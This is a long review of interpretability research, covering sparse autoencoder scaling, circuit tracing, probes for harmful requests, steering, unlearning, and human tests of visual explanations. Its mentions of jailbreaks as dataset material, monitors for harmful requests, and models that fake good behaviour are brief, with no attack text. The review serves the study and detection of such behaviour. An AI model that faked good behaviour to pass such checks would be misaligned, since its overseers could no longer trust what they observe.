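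Gao and colleagues were at first unsure whether the error should have a floor. According to *The Geometric Wall* (2026), they started with a formula that had none and added one when a wider range of sizes showed the error levelling off. They suggested that activations might contain some unstructured noise, which a dictionary can hardly compress.

A curve can also flatten because training gets worse as the dictionary grows. In Anthropic's SAE with 34 million latents, only 12 million were still active when training ended. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents could stop activating, or die. They changed the encoder's starting weights and added a loss term that trains dead latents, and only 7 per cent of latents then died in their largest SAE. A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a floor if many of the SAE's latents are dead.

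Limited training text can have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) models how activation variety and dictionary width interact, and estimates where each dictionary size saturates under a given training budget. Repeated text brings diminishing returns, so a fair test of a wider dictionary may need more varied text as well.

Training a larger dictionary takes much more compute. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Quadrupling the latents takes about 2.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about four times as much compute to process, so total compute rises about tenfold. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their errors fell more slowly as latents were added. A dictionary large enough for one model may therefore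 be too small for a larger one.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error that remains. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, a larger relative of Gemma 2 2B, with about 60 active latents each. For SAEs with W latents at one middle layer, the share of variance left unexplained was roughly

0.186 + 2.708 · W^(−0.317)

According to this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million lowers the unexplained share from 0.31 to 0.22. Adding any number of latents beyond that could lower it by at most another 0.03.

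Engels and colleagues then used linear regression to predict each SAE's error from the original activation. The part they could predict shrank as the SAEs grew, which fits the idea that a larger SAE learns directions that a smaller one missed. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed at about 12% of the variance in SAEs of very different sizes. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

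If the nonlinear error consisted of ordinary features that the original SAE lacked latents for, a new SAE trained on that error should find them. When Engels and colleagues tried this, the new SAE reconstructed its target worse than one trained on the predictable error, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear error still damaged the language model's predictions in proportion to the error's size.

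They also tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Choosing the active latents with a slower, more exact method reduced it only slightly, so the encoder limits that O'Neill and colleagues proved probably explain little of it. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more, which suggests that dictionaries can capture some of the missing structure, though not by adding latents at a single layer. The results are therefore much weaker evidence against sparse dictionaries in general than against the claim that SAEs only need more latents.

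### Latents spent on curved features

The error can also keep falling while the dictionary learns few new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, showed how this could happen with features that form a curve or a surface, such as the circle that some models use to represent the days of the week. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, each added latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents.

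A common curved feature can therefore compete with rare features for latents. Suppose a curved feature is present in 10 per cent of tokens, and one more latent would lower the loss on those tokens by 0.001. The loss averaged over all tokens would fall by 0.0001. A latent for a rare feature present in one token in 100,000 might lower the loss on those tokens by 1, but the average would fall by 0.00001. Adding another latent to the curve reduces the average loss more, although most researchers would rather have the rare feature.

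Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β) when it has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The total loss still fell along a smooth power law, so a plot of the loss would not have shown the problem.

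Michaud and colleagues did not settle whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests that they do not. Hollow spheres could absorb thousands of latents, but real features vary in strength. When they added this variation, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. An SAE that crowded many latents onto one curve should also have many nearly parallel latents, but public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had few.

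More recent evidence, however, supports the first half of the concern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B do cover curved features with groups of latents, each active in a small region. Whether this leaves too few latents for rare features depends on how many each curve takes up as the dictionary grows.

Curved features may also explain why scaling differs from layer to layer. *The Geometric Wall* points out that Gao and colleagues fitted their law at a single layer, and links the differences between layers to the structure of such features. If curved features keep the error high, a dictionary whose entries are planes or surfaces might lower it. Such a dictionary would drop the assumption that features are one-dimensional, but it could still be sparse and learned without labels.

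### Larger vision models

Scale could also help if larger networks were easier to explain. In a network with more neurons, each neuron can respond to fewer things, and a network trained on more images might rely more on features that people recognise.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether scale improves interpretability in nine image models. The models ranged from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet) to 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units, people saw images that activate the unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it more. They gave more than 130,000 responses in total.

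When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, was at least as easy to interpret as any other model, and the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. For every model, synthetic images from feature visualisation helped less than photographs.

The 80 per cent came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones that activate the unit most and least. With slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy dropped sharply for the two models tested, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance.

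This experiment is good evidence against waiting for larger vision models to make individual units readable, because people had plenty of room to improve on 80 per cent and did not. It does not give a clean scaling curve, since the models differ in design as well as size, and the largest is only 13 times the size of the smallest. It also does not cover methods that look for directions across many units, because the experiment rests on the assumption that single units are the right things to explain.

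### Circuits in larger language models

In circuit analysis, finding the relevant parts of a model has scaled better than explaining what they do. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as the version of GPT-2 used in the best-known earlier circuit study. They chose multiple-choice questions, which the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla answered at close to chance when it had to give a letter.

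Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 80 MLP layers, which process each token separately. Of these components, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. When the researchers copied the activations of those 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the first question.

Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain the heads that select the correct letter. They suspected that these heads used a position in the list, such as "the second item", and found that three dimensions were enough to describe how the heads selected among A, B, C and D. A complete explanation should also have worked when other letters replaced A to D. With random capital letters, the three-dimensional description recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The explanation was partly right, and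 the rest of the behaviour seemed to depend on the particular letters.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach to large models in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the MLP layers' outputs. Each latent can contribute to all later layers. An attribution graph for one prompt then shows how the active latents influence one another and the answer.

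A transcoder with 10 million latents had an average error of 11.5 per cent on a small 18-layer model. A transcoder with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, even though it used more than twice as many active latents per token. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need larger dictionaries.

More latents improved the graphs, with "large but diminishing returns". The biggest improvement came from a design change that let latents contribute across layers. In one example with 10 million latents, this raised the share of influence the graph could trace back to the prompt from 37 to 61 per cent.

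Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one case, they found that the model computed "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and the state capital, "Austin". When they replaced the Texas latents with California ones, the model output "Sacramento". The figure of a quarter is a rough judgement about prompts the researchers chose themselves. It is also a single data point, so it doesn't show whether a transcoder ten times as large would explain a third of prompts or nearly all of them.

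The reasons for the failures are more informative. On a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the prompt were error nodes, which represent what the transcoder missed. More latents or more training on unusual text might help. On a multiple-choice question, the graph showed that the model answered with the letter it had attended to, but not why it had attended to that letter, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Adding latents cannot fix this. Later work by Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to attention, with some success.

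Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right type of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

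One of these circuits decided how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The circuit therefore implied that a long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

When the researchers made a sparse model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Improvement with size at this scale is therefore weak evidence about models many times larger.

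The researchers have also trained sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, which then closed the string differently. This approach could avoid the need to build a sparse model as capable as the one to be explained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual nonzero weights in sparse models have a meaning that people can state, which is not true of the ordinary models it examined.

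### Whether the plotted quantity matters

A falling curve is good evidence for a method only if the quantity it plots matters for the goal. Reconstruction error can fall to zero without the SAE finding any real features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dictionary with infinitely many latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could have a latent for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised.

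Another option is to insert the SAE's reconstructions into the language model and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often report this as "loss recovered":

1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with activations erased − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the SAE is 2.2 and the loss with the activations erased is 12.0, the score is 98 per cent. But erasing a whole layer's activations raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well.

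A more demanding measure is how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the model with the SAE inserted. If ten times as much training compute lowers a model's loss by about a tenth, then a loss of 2.2 is typical of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues reported that their largest SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute.

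The compute measure is better for judging whether an SAE has captured most of what a model knows, because late training improves the loss only slightly but can add a lot of ability. But it requires a reliable scaling curve for similar models, which outside researchers often lack. It also does not show whether the latents are understandable, or whether an SAE with a lower loss is more useful for practical tasks.

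Comparisons across models of different sizes can also mislead because the share of variance explained can rise even when the error grows. The share is one minus the error divided by the variance of the activations, so if the error grows from 2 to 4 while the variance grows from 10 to 40, the share rises from 80 to 90 per cent. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual researcher's log, reports that in the middle layers of models of increasing size, the share of variance explained rose while the reconstructions preserved the models' behaviour less well. The log covers a narrow set of experiments, but the arithmetic applies generally.

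Agreement with the model's top answer may be too easy a test of a circuit. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, searched for the subnetwork of each size that best reproduces the full model's output. A small subnetwork, mostly in the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens but not the rest of the distribution. A researcher who plotted only agreement on the top answer could therefore conclude too early that the circuit was complete.

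Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, and automatic tests rated their latents as easier to interpret. But when the researchers altered activations, the effects in the replacement model matched those in the original slightly less well for larger transcoders. They also note that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still work differently from the model it imitates. For predicting what a model will do after an intervention, the match between effects is more relevant than reconstruction error or interpretability ratings.

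## Comparison with simpler methods on practical tasks

A more direct test is to compare the method with a simpler one, the baseline, on a practical task. This doesn't require knowing the network's true features. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) will eventually help with ambitious goals, such as recognising a model that fakes good behaviour, they should already make something possible that is hard without them.

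### Detecting harmful requests

The researchers tested SAEs on detecting requests with harmful intent, and expected them to have an advantage on unfamiliar data. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should have to rely on the main concepts, such as danger or violence, which should carry over to new kinds of request.

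The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful requests. They also wrapped some requests in instructions that made them harmless, such as asking how many words the text contains. The training set had 4,046 examples, and the validation set had 1,014 of the same kind. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from other collections, including requests that look toxic but are harmless. It used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless instructions, such as asking for synonyms of the key words.

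The probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

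They then tested possible repairs. The original SAEs were trained on ordinary text without conversations, so the researchers continued training them on chats. This closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, so part of the failure was fixable. Training new SAEs on chats from scratch worked about equally well. Resetting some latents so they could learn chat concepts made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training text. If the rest of the gap came from missing text or a shortage of free latents, these two changes should have helped. However, the researchers suspected that their measurements were too noisy to show small gains.

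In another follow-up, the researchers tested whether the SAE loses useful information by training a linear probe on its reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe can use all the latents at once, so a poor score cannot be due to a limit on their number. It scored only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe on familiar test examples, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE therefore missed some of the information that helps a probe generalise. With the chat-trained SAE, the drop on unfamiliar examples was still 0.039, so chat training recovered only about a fifth of the loss. The missing information is one cause of the gap, but this result does not show whether a better SAE would keep it.

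The comparison slightly understates the value of SAEs. The researchers had used SAE latents to find and remove flaws in the data, such as question marks that appeared only in harmless requests, and the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

A bigger difficulty is that Smith and colleagues became unsure whether even a perfect SAE would win this comparison. Accidental patterns in the training data may have their own latents, as the real signs of harmful intent do, and nothing ensures that a sparse probe uses the right ones. If a perfect SAE could also lose, the result is even weaker evidence about why current SAEs failed. The result is still a good reason to use a linear probe when building a monitor for harmful requests, and it contributed to the team's decision to reduce its SAE research.

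### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task may suit SAEs badly, so in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They expected SAEs to help most when training a probe is hard, so they tested four such conditions: few training examples, one class much rarer than the other, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

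If researchers train many SAE probes and report the best test score, some probes will beat simpler methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose among methods as a practitioner would. For each task, they picked the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. The change in test score measures how much a practitioner gains from having SAE probes as well as the ordinary methods.

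With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was the best choice on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, SAE probes were the best choice on the validation data for up to 40 tasks but again brought no meaningful average gain. When the labels were wrong or the test data differed, the validation data were no longer reliable for choosing a probe, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a linear probe. The SAE probe did not do better on average in either condition. The main results also held for Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs of a different design.

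An SAE probe can fail on new data because a latent responds to particular words rather than to the concept. In a task to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room", one latent scored 0.99 on English examples but only 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also used a language model to identify latents that looked irrelevant to a task, and then removed them. On two tasks this raised the score on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the drop they were trying to explain, so accidental patterns were only a small part of the problem in these cases.

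Several early gains disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. At first, all probes read only the last token of a text, and SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6 per cent on a subset of 60 datasets, but the baseline still read only the last token. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

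The result was similar when they used SAEs to find errors in datasets. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent responded to many ungrammatical sentences that had been mislabelled as grammatical. Logistic regression found such sentences too, but the latent classified them much more accurately. SAEs were also convenient, because public tools already describe many latents, and a set of latents can reveal several separate patterns, while a single probe shows only the strongest.

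Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally had lower reconstruction error with the same number of active latents, but probing scores showed only a slight upward trend, which was not statistically significant. Lower reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an SAE is more useful for probing. The comparison could have missed a small real improvement, since Chanin found that sparse probing distinguishes similar SAEs poorly.

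The researchers acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They also ran their tests at the layer where the ordinary probes did best. If a network represents a concept compactly at one layer and spreads it out at another, this choice of layer could hurt a sparse probe more than a linear one.

### Steering a model towards a concept

To steer a model with an SAE, researchers raise the value of one latent while the model writes, which should move the output towards that latent's concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested steering and detection with 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean

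3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

which counts as zero if any of the three ratings is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that ignores the concept therefore scores nothing, and so does one that repeats "baseball" without end.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
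| SAE latent with an automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and producing a concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

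Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from how the latents were labelled. Wu and colleagues had taken the concepts from automatic descriptions of the latents, which often miss what a latent responds to. When they used labelled examples to choose a latent, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the SAEs' score is little evidence that the latents capture abstract concepts. Needing labelled examples also removes the SAE's main practical advantage. *AxBench* used 144 examples per concept, which a language model could generate for less than a cent.

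Better detection did not bring better steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so the gap between detecting and steering is not specific to SAEs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly change the output, and few do both strongly. One latent in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary", but raising it a little had no effect, and raising it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another latent promotes words for hair, and raising it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

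Arad and colleagues proposed a quick test for the second kind of latent. They raise the latent while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether the words that the latent's direction favours become more likely. The test needs no labelled examples. They then repeated the *AxBench* steering task on the larger Gemma model, keeping only latents that passed.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
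|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection explains only part of the roughly threefold improvement over the original scores. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared even when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without selection, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the language model's ratings vary. Each concept in the test also has only one latent, so discarding a latent discards its concept. The higher average shows that SAEs steer well for some concepts, but selection doesn't help a user who needs one of the discarded concepts.

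In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels by matching SAE latents to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and keeping the 50 best matches. SAEs then came close to fine-tuning. Prompting scores also rose, probably because tags like "baseball" are simpler than the original concepts. The concepts differ from those in *AxBench* and were selected for having a clearly matching latent, so the result does not show that SAEs would perform as well as LoRA on the original test.

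Later work confirms that choosing latents is a separate problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more of the top-ranked latents did not steadily improve steering under any selection method tested, because some highly ranked latents had little effect or a harmful one. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two latents that both respond to "green" and promote green-related words. Suppressing one changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other leaves the answer unchanged. The second latent feeds into later latents for colour codes, and suppressing it changes the model's answer when asked for the code for green.

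The Anthropic researchers tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt, and asked a language model to rank them. A score of 0 means the ranking model always put the right latent first, and random ordering gives 0.5. The ranking model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each latent. Adding each latent's connections to later latents improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each latent makes more likely improved it to 0.355. The results are preliminary and the sample is small, and the ranking model still often put the wrong latent first.

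Better selection keeps the dictionary and changes only how people use it, so these gains show that part of the steering failure could be fixed without retraining any SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has a built-in advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. This helps to explain why SAEs do worse, but prompting is still the better choice for steering towards a concept that a user can describe, such as baseball.

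### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. They looked for latents that were often active on dangerous biology texts but rarely on ordinary text. Whenever one of these latents was active, they set it to a large negative value. They compared this with a baseline, RMU, which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on dangerous texts and preserve them on ordinary ones.

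An experiment on a single latent for natural selection and adaptation showed that the idea could work. Setting the latent to zero didn't change the model's answer to a question about bacteria in bats. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one, with over 99 per cent confidence, and barely worsened its predictions on general text. To remove more of the knowledge, the researchers had to change 10 or more latents at once. At similar levels of forgetting, changing these latents harmed answers to unrelated questions more than RMU did, but harmed predictions on general web text less.

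A control experiment used the right latents to decide when to intervene but pushed the activation in the direction of a random latent. In Gemma 2 2B this worked much worse than the original intervention, so the learned directions mattered. In an older Gemma model it worked about as well, which suggests that the SAE there only detected the topic, which a linear probe could also do, and that any large disturbance was enough to make the model fail.

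Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or the intervention would have to change a great deal. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, changed the intervention. They acted only when one of ten biology latents exceeded a small threshold, and then altered a single latent associated with refusing requests. Their measure was

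(share of general knowledge kept) × (1 − share of dangerous knowledge kept)

where both shares count only accuracy above guessing. The new method kept 88 per cent of general knowledge and 6 per cent of dangerous knowledge, for a score of 0.82. RMU kept 100 and 19 per cent, for a score of 0.81. The two methods are therefore about equal on this measure, but a developer who cannot accept any loss of general ability would still choose RMU.

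The improvement came without a new SAE, so the intervention caused at least part of the earlier failure. The study is weak evidence about how well the method would work elsewhere, because it reports the best settings for each method on one small model. Both SAE methods leave the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove the intervention.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

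In all the tasks so far, someone named the concept before using the SAE. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why SAEs did badly. When a person can name a concept, there are usually good ways to detect it or bring it about, such as labelled examples, fine-tuning or a prompt. An SAE is at a disadvantage because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, as DeepMind confirmed with probes on reconstructions. An SAE can help when a person does not know which concept to look for, because it produces a long list of candidates to search.

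Their main example is work by Movva and colleagues, who wanted to learn what makes people click on news headlines without deciding in advance what to measure. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected latents that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. Each description, such as "mentions protests", became a hypothesis. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods based on topics and word counts, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

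Errors in the latents do less harm in this kind of work. A latent for protests that misses half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests predict clicks. The researcher can then test this by labeling all the headlines for protests directly, without using the latent again.

This distinction explains much of the evidence, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were known, and some results do not fit it neatly. Finding errors in a dataset is a discovery task, yet Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could do much of it. SAEs also gave little help to the AI agents that searched for hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, though one of those agents overlooked useful active latents. Conversely, the studies by Arad, Khoriaty and their colleagues show that SAEs can become competitive with some baselines on concepts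 that people have named. Peng and colleagues allow for this and claim only that SAEs have their clearest advantage in discovery.

A fair test of the claim that SAEs are useful for discovery needs baselines as strong as those used for detection. For example, two groups could receive the same dataset and the same amount of time, one with an SAE and the other with probes and a good language model. Researchers could then count how many of each group's hypotheses hold up on new data. If the SAE group did no better, the claim would lose much of its support.

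### When several losses count as one

SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful requests, steering and, at first, removing knowledge, and also on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets. Together, these four losses are weaker evidence that the approach is wrong if they share a cause. Suppose each loss is 1.5 times as likely if the approach is wrong as if it is fixable. If the losses were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5⁴, or about 5. If one fixable defect caused all four, the later losses would add almost nothing to the first, and the ratio would stay near 1.5.

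All four studies started from concepts that people had already named, and all four used SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2 models, for some or all of their main results. Some researchers also worked on more than one of the studies. A weakness in the Gemma Scope SAEs or in the choice of tasks could therefore have affected all four studies. Kantamneni and colleagues' results on Llama are more independent because they come from a different model and different SAEs, so they count for more than another loss to simpler methods with the same SAEs would.

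Shared causes matter much less to someone choosing a tool. If Gemma Scope's SAEs are poor for a reason that researchers could fix, they are still poor today, and a developer who has only those SAEs should use the baseline that outperforms them.

Comparisons from 2026 are more mixed but do not change the overall conclusion. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares SAE latents with ordinary activations for matching material across formal languages. SAE latents raised the score by 0.03 to 0.30 when matching from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to three others. On program code in seven languages, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.06 to a gain of 0.01, and a baseline that compares text strings beat the SAE every time. SAEs can therefore beat strong baselines on some tasks, but their success on proofs did not carry over even to code,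 which is similar.

Linear probes can fail too. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies networks that store more concepts than they have dimensions, and tests methods on new combinations of familiar concepts. The difficulty shows up in the first section's example, where one feature raises a single number and another lowers it. To detect whether either feature is present, a probe must separate both high and low values from values near zero. A linear probe can't do this with a single threshold, even though the number contains the necessary information.

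In these tests, SAEs failed as well, but the slower method of sparse coding recovered the concepts. The SAE's encoder or training may therefore be a shared cause of its losses, and both can be fixed. The evidence from real models is less encouraging, since Engels and colleagues found that choosing latents more exactly only slightly reduced the unexplained part of Gemma's activations. Repeating DeepMind's experiment with sparse coding in place of the SAE would test this directly. If the gap on unfamiliar requests closed, the encoder or its training would be the cause. If the gap remained, the more likely problem would be the premise that a few directions are enough to represent harmful intent.

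## Experiments with people who use the explanations

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are made for people to look at, so a direct test is whether people who see them can predict or judge a network better than people who don't. If they can't, the explanation may be false, it may be true but hard to read in the form shown, or the task may be one that people do just as well without an explanation. Only a false explanation means the method has described the network wrongly, so the experiment needs to be designed to distinguish that case from the other two.

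### Why the pictures were convincing

*AttributionLab* (2023) recounts that early work judged saliency maps by whether they highlighted what people consider important. If a network relied on the grass to classify an image as "dog", a map that highlights the dog is wrong, but a viewer who expected the dog to be highlighted will not notice the error.

Feature visualisations were also appealing because a synthetic image of only eyes seems to show whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face. Some of this appeal comes from the constraints researchers add to make the images look natural.

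Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether people could use heatmaps to tell a classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They showed people a photograph of a bird with the Grad-CAM heatmap for the species the classifier had chosen, and asked whether the classifier was right. Participants believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.724/0.672, or about 1.08, so a convincing heatmap was almost no evidence that the prediction was correct. For photographs of everyday objects, the ratio was about 1.3.

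### Predicting what a unit responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the task used in the 2023 study of scale in vision models. Participants saw images that activate a unit of GoogLeNet strongly and others that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. Without examples, they were close to chance. With feature visualisations as examples, they were right 82 per cent of the time, so these synthetic images did carry information. With ordinary photographs, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered almost four seconds faster.

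In a second experiment, people with experience of neural networks did no better than lay people, so unfamiliarity with the visualisations does not explain why photographs helped more. Photographs also helped more on units that the inventors of the visualisation method had chosen as especially interpretable. The comparison may favour photographs unfairly because the test images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images.

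Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found that participants in this kind of test can rule out the wrong photograph because it resembles the weakly activating examples. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, but they scored 60.0 per cent for one network and 53.6 per cent for another. When Colin and colleagues measured each network against its own baseline, the two networks swapped places in the 2023 study's ranking. Borowski and colleagues' main finding still holds, because participants also did better with photographs than with synthetic images when they saw a single strongly activating example and no weak ones, scoring 73 per cent against about 65.

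The same group then tested whether feature visualisations show what causes a unit to respond, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, and covered the square patch that mattered most to the unit in one copy and the patch that mattered least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activates the unit more. They were right 60 per cent of the time without examples, 67 per cent with feature visualisations, and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs or other displays. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is right 63 per cent of the time, so people could do much of the task without any explanation.

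Confusion about the task was not the main problem, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher. One display used photographs that were blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most. It helped no more than the others, even though it showed people where the cause was. Many units may therefore have no description that a person can pick up from nine images of any type. The experiment is good evidence against feature visualisations having a special advantage in showing what causes a unit to respond, but weaker evidence that they are false. Geirhos and colleagues later addressed that second question more directly by proving that a unit's peak does not determine its other responses.

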